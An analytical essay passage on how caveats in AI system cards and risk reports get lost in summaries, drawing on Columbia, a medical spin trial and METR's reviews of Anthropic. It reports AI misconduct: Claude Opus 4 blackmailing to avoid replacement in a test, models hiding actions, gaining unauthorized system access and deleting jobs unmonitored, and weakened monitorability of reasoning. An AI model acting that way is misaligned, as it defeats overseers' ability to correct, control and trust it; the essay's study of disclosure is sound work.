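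The decline in monitorability may also affect the alignment results. If the flags in the simulation came partly from monitors that read Astra's reasoning, some of the drop could mean that the monitors saw less. In its overview, OpenAI cited Astra's good alignment results to put the decline in monitorability in perspective, but its item on alignment doesn't warn that poorer monitoring might make those results look better than they are. A review on the forum LessWrong, also titled *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), accepts most of OpenAI's main claims but raises a related objection, that some of the "better aligned" behaviour may be a warning sign. It also says that the claims about hidden messages go beyond the evidence.

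### Why most readers depend on the summary

Few people could have traced these findings back to the card on launch day. Some cards are as long as a book. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has 319 pages. At 300 words a page and 240 words a minute, it would take more than six and a half hours to read, not counting time spent studying the charts.

Even dedicated readers skim or skip parts of these documents. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a 2026 LessWrong review of that card, passes quickly over whatever had changed little since the previous models, and remarks that with a document this long one eventually has to "skip over various things". Mowshowitz began his review of the November card by explaining that he had read so many cards that he now concentrates on what is new. He covered the training section in one sentence because it did not differ in any important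 way from earlier versions.

Looking for what is new is an efficient way to read a series of similar documents, but it works badly for caveats. A regular reviewer has little reason to repeat a weakness that applies to every model, so someone who reads about only one model may never hear of it. If the developer also stops repeating the caveat, as Anthropic did with its doubts about LAB-Bench, that reader can't find it in the current card either.

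Journalists have less time than reviewers. A reporter covering Astra on 3 September could read OpenAI's announcement in a few minutes and find a ready-made description, two striking numbers and customer quotations. The fuller discussion of limitations came out six days later, after the first articles were online, and a reporter would have had to check the card's change log to know about it.

Most of the intended readers of a long report will not look beyond its summary, so they will miss a caveat placed elsewhere even if the author has done nothing to hide it. But a shorter system card would not necessarily be better. Socket could criticize OpenAI's announcement because OpenAI had published the unwelcome results in the card. If OpenAI had cut those pages, outsiders would have had only the announcement.

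A summary can also keep a caveat in very few words. In the executive summary of its September card, Anthropic followed its decision on the biological threshold with "We hold this judgment with some uncertainty." This is far better than omitting the caveat, but as with McCormack's remark about "a lot of uncertainty", readers learn that there is doubt without learning what causes it or in which direction the judgment might be wrong.

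In a long report, the summary can even contradict the body. When Anthropic released the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, the summary gave the alignment risk as "low" and the body gave it as "very low". Anthropic treats these as separate ratings, so anyone who read only the summary got the wrong one, which in this case overstated the risk. Anthropic corrected the summary on 25 June, 16 days later.

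### Blackmail in a fictional company

News coverage can exaggerate a danger in the same way, by separating a result from its conditions. In May 2025 Anthropic published a system card of about 120 pages for its Claude 4 models. In one test, Claude Opus 4 acted as an assistant at a fictional company, with access to e-mails which implied that it would soon be replaced by another model and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Anthropic also instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. In 84 per cent of runs, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail by threatening to reveal the affair, even when the e-mails said that its replacement shared its values.

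Anthropic said in the same passage that it had designed the scenario to leave the model only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. With more options, the model strongly preferred ethical ones, such as e-mailing pleas to the people in charge. In its overview of the alignment findings, Anthropic described such extreme actions as "rare and difficult to elicit", though more common than in earlier models.

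The headlines included none of this. The BBC's was *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* (2025), and TechCrunch's was *Anthropic's new AI model turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline* (2025). A person who read only these could easily have thought that the model usually blackmails people who try to switch it off, or that it had already blackmailed somebody, when the engineer and the affair were both fictional. Both outlets explained that Anthropic had left the model with few alternatives, but only further down the article, where most people wouldn't see it.

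The test does support the worrying conclusion that the model was capable of choosing blackmail without anyone asking it to. Researchers build extreme scenarios to discover such behaviour. But 84 per cent is the rate in one situation that Anthropic had arranged to produce the behaviour, and it doesn't measure how often the model would do this in an office. Anthropic's own summary had the opposite fault, because someone who read only "rare and difficult to elicit" would have been surprised to learn that the model did it more than four times out of five in one scenario.

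### A trial of spin in medical abstracts

These cases show that summaries lose caveats, but they can't show how much the loss changes what readers believe. Medicine has better evidence, from an experiment called the SPIIN trial. *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results of Randomized Controlled Trials in the Field of Cancer* (Boutron, Altman and colleagues, 2014) reports the experiment, which studied the short summaries at the front of journal articles. The paper defines spin as reporting that persuades readers that a treatment works better than the results show.

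The researchers chose published trials of cancer treatments that had found no statistically significant benefit on their main measure, but whose abstracts had a favourable conclusion. They then rewrote each abstract to remove the spin. A web-based system randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read one abstract, 150 with spin and 150 without. The clinicians had research experience, since they were recruited from among trial investigators, reviewers of French research grants and people who had written trial reports. None knew what the experiment was testing.

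For the main question, clinicians rated how beneficial the treatment seemed on a scale from 0 to 10. Those who read the version with spin gave ratings 0.71 points higher on average (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35). The width of that interval implies a standard deviation of about 2.8 points in individual ratings, so the effect was about a quarter of a standard deviation. If one clinician were picked at random from each group, the one who had read the spin would give the higher rating about 57 times in 100, compared with 50 if the spin had no effect.

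Clinicians who read the spin also rated the trial as less rigorous, by 0.59 points, which suggests that some of them noticed a problem, but they still rated the treatment more highly. They were 0.77 points more interested in reading the full article, which might have corrected their impression. Boutron and colleagues found no significant difference in how important the clinicians considered the study or in whether they thought another trial was necessary.

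The effect is small, and the lower end of the interval is close to zero. But because both groups read about the same trials, the experiment isolates the influence of wording, which no collection of bad slides can do. It also shows that training does not fully protect people from a misleading summary. The result is less useful for predicting how a system card's summary affects the public. The clinicians judged one short abstract in a field they knew and made no decision about a patient. Someone reading about an AI model may know much less, and may see the same claim repeated in the announcement, the news and the developer's advertising.

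## Differences between the private and the public report

Boeing's engineers wrote their slides for people inside the shuttle programme. Caveats were lost as the finding moved up to the managers, but a manager who wanted to know more could have phoned the engineers. AI developers also write for outsiders, including competitors and people looking for ways to misuse a model. A developer may therefore prepare a full report for its own staff and perhaps a few outside reviewers, and a redacted version for the public. Public readers can seldom tell whether the developer has removed a caveat, or why.

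Withholding information can do harm even when there is a good reason for it. For example, NASA's managers turned down pictures of Columbia's wing without knowing how good the military's secret cameras were.

### Reasons for leaving material out

The easiest reason to defend for leaving a detail out of the public report is that it would help someone do harm. Suppose testers find a way of phrasing questions that gets a model to explain how to grow a dangerous virus. The developer can withhold the phrasing but still report that testers found one, how often it worked and whether the weakness remains. Readers then learn how serious the problem is without learning how to exploit it.

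This reason for withholding information is often temporary. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed that over eleven months it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors without its bioweapon filters, as The Next Web reported. Announcing the gap while it was open would have been reckless, but keeping it secret after it was closed would mainly have protected the company's reputation.

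People disagree more about redacting details that would help competitors, such as how a company trains its models or what its unreleased models can do. Every business keeps some such secrets, but AI developers can also argue that if rapid progress is dangerous, explaining how to speed it up would make matters worse. This argument has some force, but the same redaction also protects the company's lead, and outsiders can't tell which purpose mattered more. The more AI speeds up research, the stronger the company's case for secrecy becomes, even though the public also has a greater need to know.

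A company may also leave out a result because it would embarrass the company, put off customers or lower the share price. Anthropic had a lot at stake in late 2026, when it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Its filing for the sale showed third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Developers' safety policies create a less obvious motive. A company that admits to crossing a threshold must take the steps its policy prescribes, so it has an incentive to conclude that it is just below the threshold.

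### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

One threshold in Anthropic's policy is the point where AI doubles the pace of AI progress. The LessWrong post *AI hallucinating misleading information* quotes the definition as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress". METR, the independent evaluator, calls this an early warning threshold, so a company could cross it while the risk of catastrophe was still low.

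In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) told investors much the same thing that day.

METR also read the private version, which was less definite. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2, and that the company thought this figure more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, which is 1.5 per cent below the threshold. METR thought Anthropic would have informed readers better by describing the factor as about 2 instead of below 2.

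In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks were low from the models the company had on 15 July, the Risk Report's cut-off date. METR also thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold by then. These judgments are compatible, since an early warning is useful only if it comes while the risk is still low.

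METR (2026) had been similarly split on the February report, accepting the rating but finding the published evidence inadequate. The August dispute was over whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold it had set itself. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further than METR's official verdict, writing that the threshold seemed to have "already been crossed" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). But she was writing in November, with evidence up to October, so her view is a weaker guide to where Anthropic stood in July.

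### METR's estimate and the missing evidence

On the same day, METR published a larger study of its own, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

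Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on clearly specified tasks. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

Part of the evidence was an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. On Anthropic's version of the index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration but was very unsure, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share.

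Readers can't check much of the rest. METR wrote that it could share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic described these redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its safety policy, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster, which is both a commercial argument and a safety one.

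METR had kept the right to tell readers when Anthropic redacted something and whether findings depended on the missing material. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, though some items were hard to describe without revealing them. It also warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not have settled the question. But METR, quoted by Brinsa, said the redactions left readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

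According to Mowshowitz's summary of the study, METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore have to take on trust what may be the study's most alarming conclusion. Mowshowitz infers that METR saw a stronger case for acceleration than it could publish. If he is right, the redactions made the acceleration look less certain than it was.

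The data that Anthropic did allow METR to publish show how much private information can matter. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with the Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old pace. METR's chart also includes unreleased models, and he thinks that including them defeats the argument.

Private evidence can also be weaker than public evidence. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that its most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A person who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for a training run, and the company was improving its models only about twice as fast as before. Anthropic would have misled readers far more by publishing the staff's figure without explanation than by leaving it out.

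The summary line of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) gives the pace as around twice that of a year ago but omits two of METR's caveats, the range from 1.3 to 3 and the restriction to well-specified tasks.

### Whether the public sentence was false, softened or fair

A critic could call Anthropic's August sentence false because the company wrote "not yet" about something it privately thought might already have happened. If a bridge inspector tells drivers that a bridge is not overloaded but tells colleagues that it plausibly is, the drivers have reason to feel deceived. METR's figures also give about a 40% chance that the factor is above 2, if one reads the interval around 1.9 as a rough probability distribution.

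But those figures run to October, and they measure the whole acceleration, including the part that AI did not cause. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the rise from 1 to 1.9, its contribution is a factor of about 1.72. On the other hand, AI was already helping researchers between March 2024 and October 2025, the period METR used for comparison. If it had made them, say, 15 per cent faster, the factor compared with no AI at all would be 1.72 × 1.15, or 1.98. Because the result depends so heavily on such assumptions, nobody outside Anthropic can show that the sentence was false. It was also not a lie if the company believed its private estimate.

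Anthropic's defenders can say the sentence was a fair summary. The company's best guess was below 2, and it thought that guess was probably too high. A threshold is either met or not, and on the best guess Anthropic had not met it. Readers could tell from the word "yet" to expect a change. Those who read further could also see that the models' capabilities were growing faster than a straight line, as *AI hallucinating misleading information* points out. METR also agreed with the most important conclusion, that the risk of catastrophe was low.

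However, "not yet by a factor of 2" is as true of 1.2 as it is of 1.97, and readers would want to know which was closer when deciding how worried to be. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is also tiny compared with the uncertainty in any such estimate. By putting the figure below 2 without any sign of doubt, Anthropic made the finding sound smaller and more settled than its own evidence showed. The sentence is therefore better described as softened than as false or fair.

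Anthropic could have written that AI had probably made its research slightly less than twice as fast, but might have more than doubled its speed. Attackers would have learned nothing from this and competitors almost nothing, so neither reason can explain why the doubt was missing. McCandlish publicly wrote something similar in November: "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much." The company may have wanted a short, clear statement, or it may have been reluctant to admit how near the threshold was. There is no public evidence of which.

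Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* is more careful. It gives a figure of eight times as many lines of code per engineer per day, and immediately calls it "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". That caveat makes the acceleration sound smaller, whereas the admission missing from the August sentence would have made it sound larger. A company that published only caveats that make the acceleration sound smaller would mislead people, even if each caveat were correct. But two examples aren't enough to show a pattern, and Anthropic also left out of the August sentence its private opinion that the estimate was probably too high, which would have been reassuring.

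### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's public position on the threshold changed quickly over the following three months. Some of the later statements come from the filing for its share sale, which it amended twice in November. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the two amendments with the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2.

| Date (2026) | Document | Anthropic's position |
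|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Public risk report | AI speeds up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| 22 September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | Internal measures do not show that AI has caused a sustained doubling |
| Early November | First amendment to the filing | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | The model does not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
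| 10 November | Second amendment to the filing | The company has met the threshold |

Anthropic explained in the second amendment that it had based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Zinner points out that this and the system card's statement from a day earlier can both be true, because the card's statement is about a single model and the amendment's is about where the company's research is going. Still, a customer who had read only the card and an investor who had read only the filing would probably have disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold.

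The filing also affects how to read the August sentence, which described only the current speed. If expected progress already counted towards the threshold in August, a factor just below 2 and rising would have been a good reason to say that the company had met it. An outsider would have to check which version of the threshold applied, because Anthropic had changed it since its February report. A section starting on page 13 explains the change.

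The second amendment came five days after METR published its findings. METR may have pressured Anthropic into making it, or Anthropic may have acted on its own data. Before METR published anything, the company had already told investors that it might soon meet the threshold.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks that Anthropic's original filing played down danger to investors "quite a lot", as one might expect of a company. The incentives are less simple for automated research. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, which gives Anthropic a reason to disclose the risk. They may also welcome the disclosure, since Mowshowitz reads the filing as presenting the use of AI to improve AI as the company's core business plan, without which it would lose to its rivals. A wish to please investors therefore does not explain the cautious figure in August well, because a higher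 one might have pleased them more. A wish to stay below the threshold would fit better, though that too is speculation.

### Other companies

Private and public accounts also differ at other companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study the risk that AI agents inside the companies could act against their developers. METR tested internal models, read non-public evidence and wrote a private report for each company. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could then decide which non-public evidence METR was allowed to disclose, but had no editorial control.

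METR stated that none of the four participants had redacted anything important to its conclusions, except where noted in the public report. Its findings at Anthropic in the autumn were quite different. The difference in subject may partly explain this, since evidence about how quickly a company is improving its models is probably more useful to a competitor than evidence about whether its agents might go rogue. xAI did not participate, so METR's assurance does not cover it.

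OpenAI provided a different kind of private information before it released GPT-5 in August 2025. It answered an "assurance checklist" from METR, and METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading. With a checklist, a company can confirm specific facts without publishing the documents behind them. Outsiders still have to trust that the answers are honest and that the evaluator asked the right questions.

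Omissions are harder to judge when no outsider has seen the full report. Meta, for example, was vaguer about the training data for LLaMA 2 than for the first LLaMA. It could have been protecting a trade secret or avoiding lawsuits over the sources, and a reader can't tell which.

None of these cases puts a company's private estimate next to its public sentence, as the August risk report does. Anthropic is the main example partly because it let METR read both and describe the difference. Outsiders can't catch a company softening an estimate they never see, so the lack of similar findings about OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI is not evidence that they are more candid. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, his review of the August report, Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for revealing alarming things it did not have to disclose, provided that it was not "silently omitting the worst of it", which outsiders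 usually cannot check.

### How outsiders can judge an omission

Outsiders can start by asking what someone could do with the missing text. A training method would help a competitor, and a successful way around a safeguard would help an attacker. A sentence admitting that an estimate might be too low helps neither, so a company needs another reason to remove it. It also matters whether the company removed evidence or a caveat, because readers who see a conclusion without evidence know they are taking it on trust, but they may not realize there is anything to doubt if a caveat is missing.

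Another sign is whether the company publishes things that hurt it. Anthropic disclosed the missing bioweapon filters and raised its own misalignment rating in the same report that contained the softened sentence. This suggests it wasn't hiding bad news in general, but it doesn't show that any particular sentence was candid, because a company can be open about one problem and evasive about another.

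If a company is really worried about competitors, it should be willing to show the material to people who don't compete with it. Anthropic passes this test to some extent, since it gave METR unusually broad access and let METR publish a conclusion more worrying than Anthropic's own. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the study at all, but thinks Congress should demand the full version, by subpoena if necessary. A company with a sound commercial reason for redacting could object to losing control of the material, but it could hardly claim that members of Congress would use it to train a rival model.

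Small omissions can be revealing because they are easy to fix. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, discusses a claim that Anthropic's Mythos model had made the company's employees four times more productive. It asks Anthropic to publish the survey question behind the claim and how long people spent answering it, and to say so if the company doesn't put much weight on the survey. These disclosures seem unlikely to help a competitor.

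The best evidence of how the two versions differ comes from a reviewer who has read both, as METR did for Anthropic's pilot report (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). The value of such a review depends on its terms, which have varied a good deal even between METR and Anthropic. In September, METR (2026) summarized its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 for a system card. In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a short review of that section of the August report.

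| METR's work in 2026 | Evidence from the company | The company's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report | Internal models and non-public evidence from four companies | Could withhold non-public evidence; no editorial control |
| Summary for Mythos 5.1, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and ten working days of access to the model | Could review and edit the text before METR signed off |
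| Misalignment review, October | The internal risk report only | Could redact any part or veto publication |
| Acceleration study, November | Internal data, the private risk report and about fifteen interviews | Could redact non-public information, but METR could tell readers that it had |

The power to veto a review is the most damaging, because outsiders then see only the reviews the company allows. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic made no redactions to theirs and that they did not change any conclusion during Anthropic's review of the text. This is reassuring about their review, but readers would never have heard of one that Anthropic had blocked. Anthropic removed far more from the November study, but the study's terms let METR tell readers that important evidence was missing, and Anthropic could not prevent this.

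## Whether the Columbia comparison holds for system cards

METR found that Anthropic had softened a sentence about the speed of its research, but nobody has shown that the sentence led anyone into a bad decision. The comparison with Columbia implies something worse than poor wording. Spelled out, it is an argument with four premises:

1. Developers place or word caveats in system cards so that the intended readers miss them.
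2. Someone who is able to act relies on the card.
3. That reader would act differently if the caveat were plain.
4. The resulting error could be grave and hard to reverse.

If all four are true, a badly handled caveat in a system card could contribute to a disaster. The argument also applies to risk reports, which provide much of the best evidence for it.

### Whether readers miss the caveats

A system card has far more room than a slide, including whole sections for limitations. Developers also use these documents to admit things that make them look bad. Mowshowitz was sceptical of Anthropic's risk reports at first, but changed his mind in August 2026, when the company revealed so many of its own failures. While training several models, Anthropic had accidentally exposed their written reasoning to the process that graded them, which can teach a model to hide what it is doing. A bug in a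 dataset meant to teach a model to admit misbehaviour had instead taught an early version to misbehave. An agent that nobody was monitoring had deleted other jobs on a sensitive computing cluster.

The missing bioweapon filters were the longest-running of these failures. According to The Next Web, a setting meant only for internal use had switched off the filters and the logging for about 50,000 contractors. Anthropic later had a model check everything the contractors had typed, and it marked 1,197 conversations as high-risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the others came from people testing the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and found no clear misuse. Even so, Anthropic wrote that "other, similar issues unknown to us" were now more likely, and it raised its rating of the weapons risk from "very low" in February to "low".

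Anthropic describes the safety policy behind these reports as voluntary, but its *Responsible Scaling Policy* commits the company to reporting noteworthy cases in which its safeguards differed from what it had described. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, also note that EU and California law oblige developers of the largest models to disclose safety risks. Mowshowitz still thinks Anthropic revealed a good deal it did not have to.

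Voluntary disclosure is strong evidence that a problem wasn't concealed, but weaker evidence that it wasn't buried where readers would miss it. Boeing's engineers also volunteered the caveat on slide 6. Anthropic described the missing filters in section 4.5.8.2.2, five levels down in the numbering. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, by a security blogger, called the change to the February rating "quiet".

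Mowshowitz's more serious complaint concerns caveats that readers can find. He writes that Anthropic essentially concedes his objections at several points but leaves its conclusions unchanged. For example, its first claim about misalignment is that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. In a separate section, it acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were wrong. The conclusion on slide 6 similarly depended on the size of the test pieces, but Boeing's engineers did not explain the connection, whereas Anthropic did. Anthropic also let its doubts affect its overall rating, calling the risk "low" although it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low".

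Some summaries put the evidence against a rating next to the rating itself. In the summary table of an earlier assessment, Anthropic reported that it had seen a model take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, and that previous versions had occasionally tried to hide what they were doing. The same table gives the overall rating, "very low", so anyone who reads the rating there is unlikely to miss these findings.

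The first premise is better supported for models that anyone can download. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Almost all had a model card, but a quarter had no specific safety fields, and safety information was "frequently buried" in general description files. Developers who mentioned risks often used a stock phrase such as "may generate harmful content", without explaining what they had tested or how the model had failed. Popular models were no better documented than obscure ones. Mamirov and colleagues found that over 90 per cent of the 100 cards they sampled covered the technical categories, but often fewer than half covered the categories most important for safety.

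### Who relies on a card, and when

The people who decide whether to release a model don't depend on the public system card. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy, receive each risk report along with staff criticisms of it and decide whether the assessment is adequate. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern the company, normally see the same material after the decision, and the public gets a redacted version. A system card usually comes out with the model, so outsiders can read it only after the company has decided to release the model. Risk reports come out every three to six months and mostly cover models already in use.

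The closest counterpart to slide 6 is therefore the internal material that executives read, which outsiders rarely see. Outsiders got a glimpse of it in August, when Anthropic had Mythos 5, one of its own models, review a draft of the misalignment section with access to internal messages and documents. The Next Web reports that, according to the review, the decision to raise the misalignment rating was "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. If so, Anthropic's executives heard much more argument than NASA's Mission Management Team did. The review also called one section "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic accepted the criticism as fair but published the report anyway, saying it would have addressed the point in more detail if it had had more time.

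Test results may not sway even insiders much. The researcher who reviewed three companies' evaluation reports in June 2025 did not expect the results to change safeguards, training or release decisions much, and doubted that they did much to inform governments either. There was at least one exception a month earlier, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than Claude Sonnet 4 because it thought Opus 4 might have dangerous biological capabilities. But Mowshowitz expects companies to apply their thresholds loosely, restricting an obviously dangerous model that technically fell below a threshold and finding a way around the rule for a model that crossed one but seemed harmless. If he is right, the executives' general impression of a model matters more than any single result, and a better-worded caveat would make little difference to them.

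Outsiders, by contrast, have little else to go on. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, names users, regulators and external researchers as the audience for these documents. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) goes further and defines frontier AI safety claims partly as ones liable to influence public governance, standards or purchasing. These descriptions of what the documents are for don't prove that a regulator or buyer has ever based a decision on one. There is better evidence that researchers use them. For instance, the assessment in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* draws on what the company has published.

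| Reader | What they see, and when | What they can still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The full report and staff criticisms, before approval | Whether to release or keep developing a model, and with what safeguards |
| Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | The same material, usually after approval | Whether to challenge the decision or ask for an outside review |
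| Customers | The public card, on release day | Whether to use the model, and for which tasks |
| Regulators | The public card, on release day or later | Whether to ask questions, investigate or write new rules |
| Outside researchers | The public card, on release day or later | What to test and what to dispute |
| Investors | The public report, often through the news | Whether to put money into the company |
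| Developers building on a downloadable model | The model card, when they download the files | Whether to build on it, and what protections to add |

A card can also influence decisions before anyone outside reads it. Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, reviewed 37 proposals for documenting AI and 22 studies of how such documents work in practice. The proposals are partly meant to make people think about a risk, and perhaps act on it, by having them write it down. The studies found that staff often lacked the time or incentive to write good documentation, and that the work fitted badly into their routines. Winecoff and Bogen also warn that dense technical reports of more than 50 pages may be inaccessible to people without technical training. Many customers and officials lack that training, so some of the readers who depend most on the public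 card are also among the least likely to find a caveat in the middle of it.

The second premise therefore holds for outsiders, whose decisions mostly come after the release. A late warning can still be useful. Columbia, for example, stayed in orbit for eight more days after the engineers' briefing.

### Whether a plainer caveat would change anything

Linda Ham did not think that knowing more about the damage would help. On 21 January she told her Mission Management Team that the strike was not really a factor during the flight because "there is not much we can ...". She was more interested in whether NASA's justification for flying after earlier foam losses was sound, since a flawed one could delay the next launch. Notes obtained by the Columbia Accident Investigation Board record her giving the same explanation for dropping the request for pictures, that "even if we saw something, we couldn't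 do anything about it". Someone who believes this has little reason to study a caveat about damage, however clear it is.

Rodney Rocha, the engineers' co-chair, disagreed. In an e-mail that afternoon he wrote that there were options to discuss "despite some nay-sayers", such as adjusting the temperature of the shuttle's structure in orbit and avoiding certain re-entry paths.

After the accident, the board asked NASA to work out what it could have done if it had found the hole in the wing early. One option was for astronauts to climb out and pack the hole with metal tools and scraps of titanium from the cabin. A bag of water, frozen in space, would have held the metal in place. The crew would then have flown a gentler re-entry and bailed out before landing. NASA rated this option "high risk" because it could not verify that the patch would survive.

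The other option was a rescue by the shuttle Atlantis, which was due to launch on 1 March. By working around the clock, NASA could have had it ready by 10 February without skipping necessary tests. Columbia's crew could have made their supplies last until 15 February, when carbon dioxide in the cabin would have reached its limit. Atlantis would have gone up with four astronauts and pulled alongside Columbia, and the seven crew members would have crossed over in spacesuits and returned on Atlantis. NASA would have had to risk the same kind of foam strike on Atlantis. The board called the plan "challenging but feasible", provided that nothing went wrong with the preparations or the countdown.

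The rescue depended on managers knowing before the seventh day of the flight, 22 January, that the damage could be catastrophic. The engineers presented slide 6 on the ninth day. In NASA's study, astronauts inspect the wing on 20 January and Atlantis is ready 21 days later. If a clearer slide had led to an inspection on 25 January, the same 21 days would have ended on 15 February, when the air was due to run out. Even that deadline assumes that the crew had begun saving supplies five days before the inspection. Ham was therefore wrong on 21 January, when a rescue was still possible, but closer to being right by the time of the engineers' briefing. An honest title on slide 6 could have persuaded managers to attempt something, but probably too late for the best option, a rescue by Atlantis.

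Readers of system cards have easier options. A customer can keep a model away from certain tasks or have a person check its work, and a regulator can ask for the missing evidence, though it is less certain that they would. The best sign that bad news prompts action comes from the developers. After the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI, Anthropic searched its own past tests. According to Mowshowitz, it found that models in one evaluation had unintended internet access 141,006 times without anyone noticing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that in three incidents the models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems.

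A disclosure doesn't always have this effect. Anthropic said it disclosed the missing filters partly so that other developers would check for the same gap, but The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable. Rivals may have checked without saying so. The third premise is most plausible when the caveat names a specific weakness, not just "some uncertainty", and the reader can do something about it.

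### Whether anyone could undo the error

Once Columbia had fired its engines to leave orbit, it could not go back to orbit, and a mistake about the wing would kill all seven crew members.

A hosted model runs on its developer's computers, so the developer can restrict or withdraw it. The Next Web describes a second failure at Anthropic, in which a few contractors obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. One of these models was Mythos Preview, among the company's most capable, which ran without the filters that block dangerous biology. Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it had already been open for several weeks. The other filter gap lasted eleven months. A developer can often reverse errors with hosted models, but only after someone notices them. Anthropic's policy likewise states that, for sabotage by AI systems, irreversible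 "would generally mean unnoticed".

Withdrawing a model also doesn't take back the answers people have already received, and some mistakes carry over into later models. Mowshowitz thinks that exposing models' reasoning to the grading process has permanently reduced how much anyone can rely on that reasoning, both in those models and in future ones. The possible harm is far greater than the loss of a shuttle. Anthropic estimates that even a 1 per cent yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. But many things besides a badly placed caveat would have to go wrong to cause such a catastrophe.

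Developers can't recall a downloadable model, because other people have copies. Chae and colleagues note that the developer often has no practical way to monitor how people use the model or to fix a problem. Only about a fifth of the 500 models came with an acceptable use policy, and most had licences that put few limits on use. The card is one of the last opportunities to warn people, but safety information in these cards is often thin or buried. Many of the 500 models are probably too weak to help with anything catastrophic, so a missing caveat would do limited harm. The fourth premise is strongest for a highly capable model that anyone can download.

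### A true conclusion on poor evidence

A system card's conclusion can be true even if the evidence for it is bad. The same thing happened at NASA just before Columbia. After foam hit a booster on STS-112, the engineers responsible for the fuel tank argued that it was safe to keep flying because nothing had changed and foam had not endangered a shuttle in 112 flights. Ham e-mailed her boss on 21 January that this "rationale was lousy then and still is". But the next flight, STS-113, returned safely, as its managers had expected.

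Columbia flew next. The board found that managers and engineers had a strong incentive to reuse the justification because it had been accepted only one mission earlier. Poor evidence that had done no harm on the earlier flight left people too confident on Columbia's.

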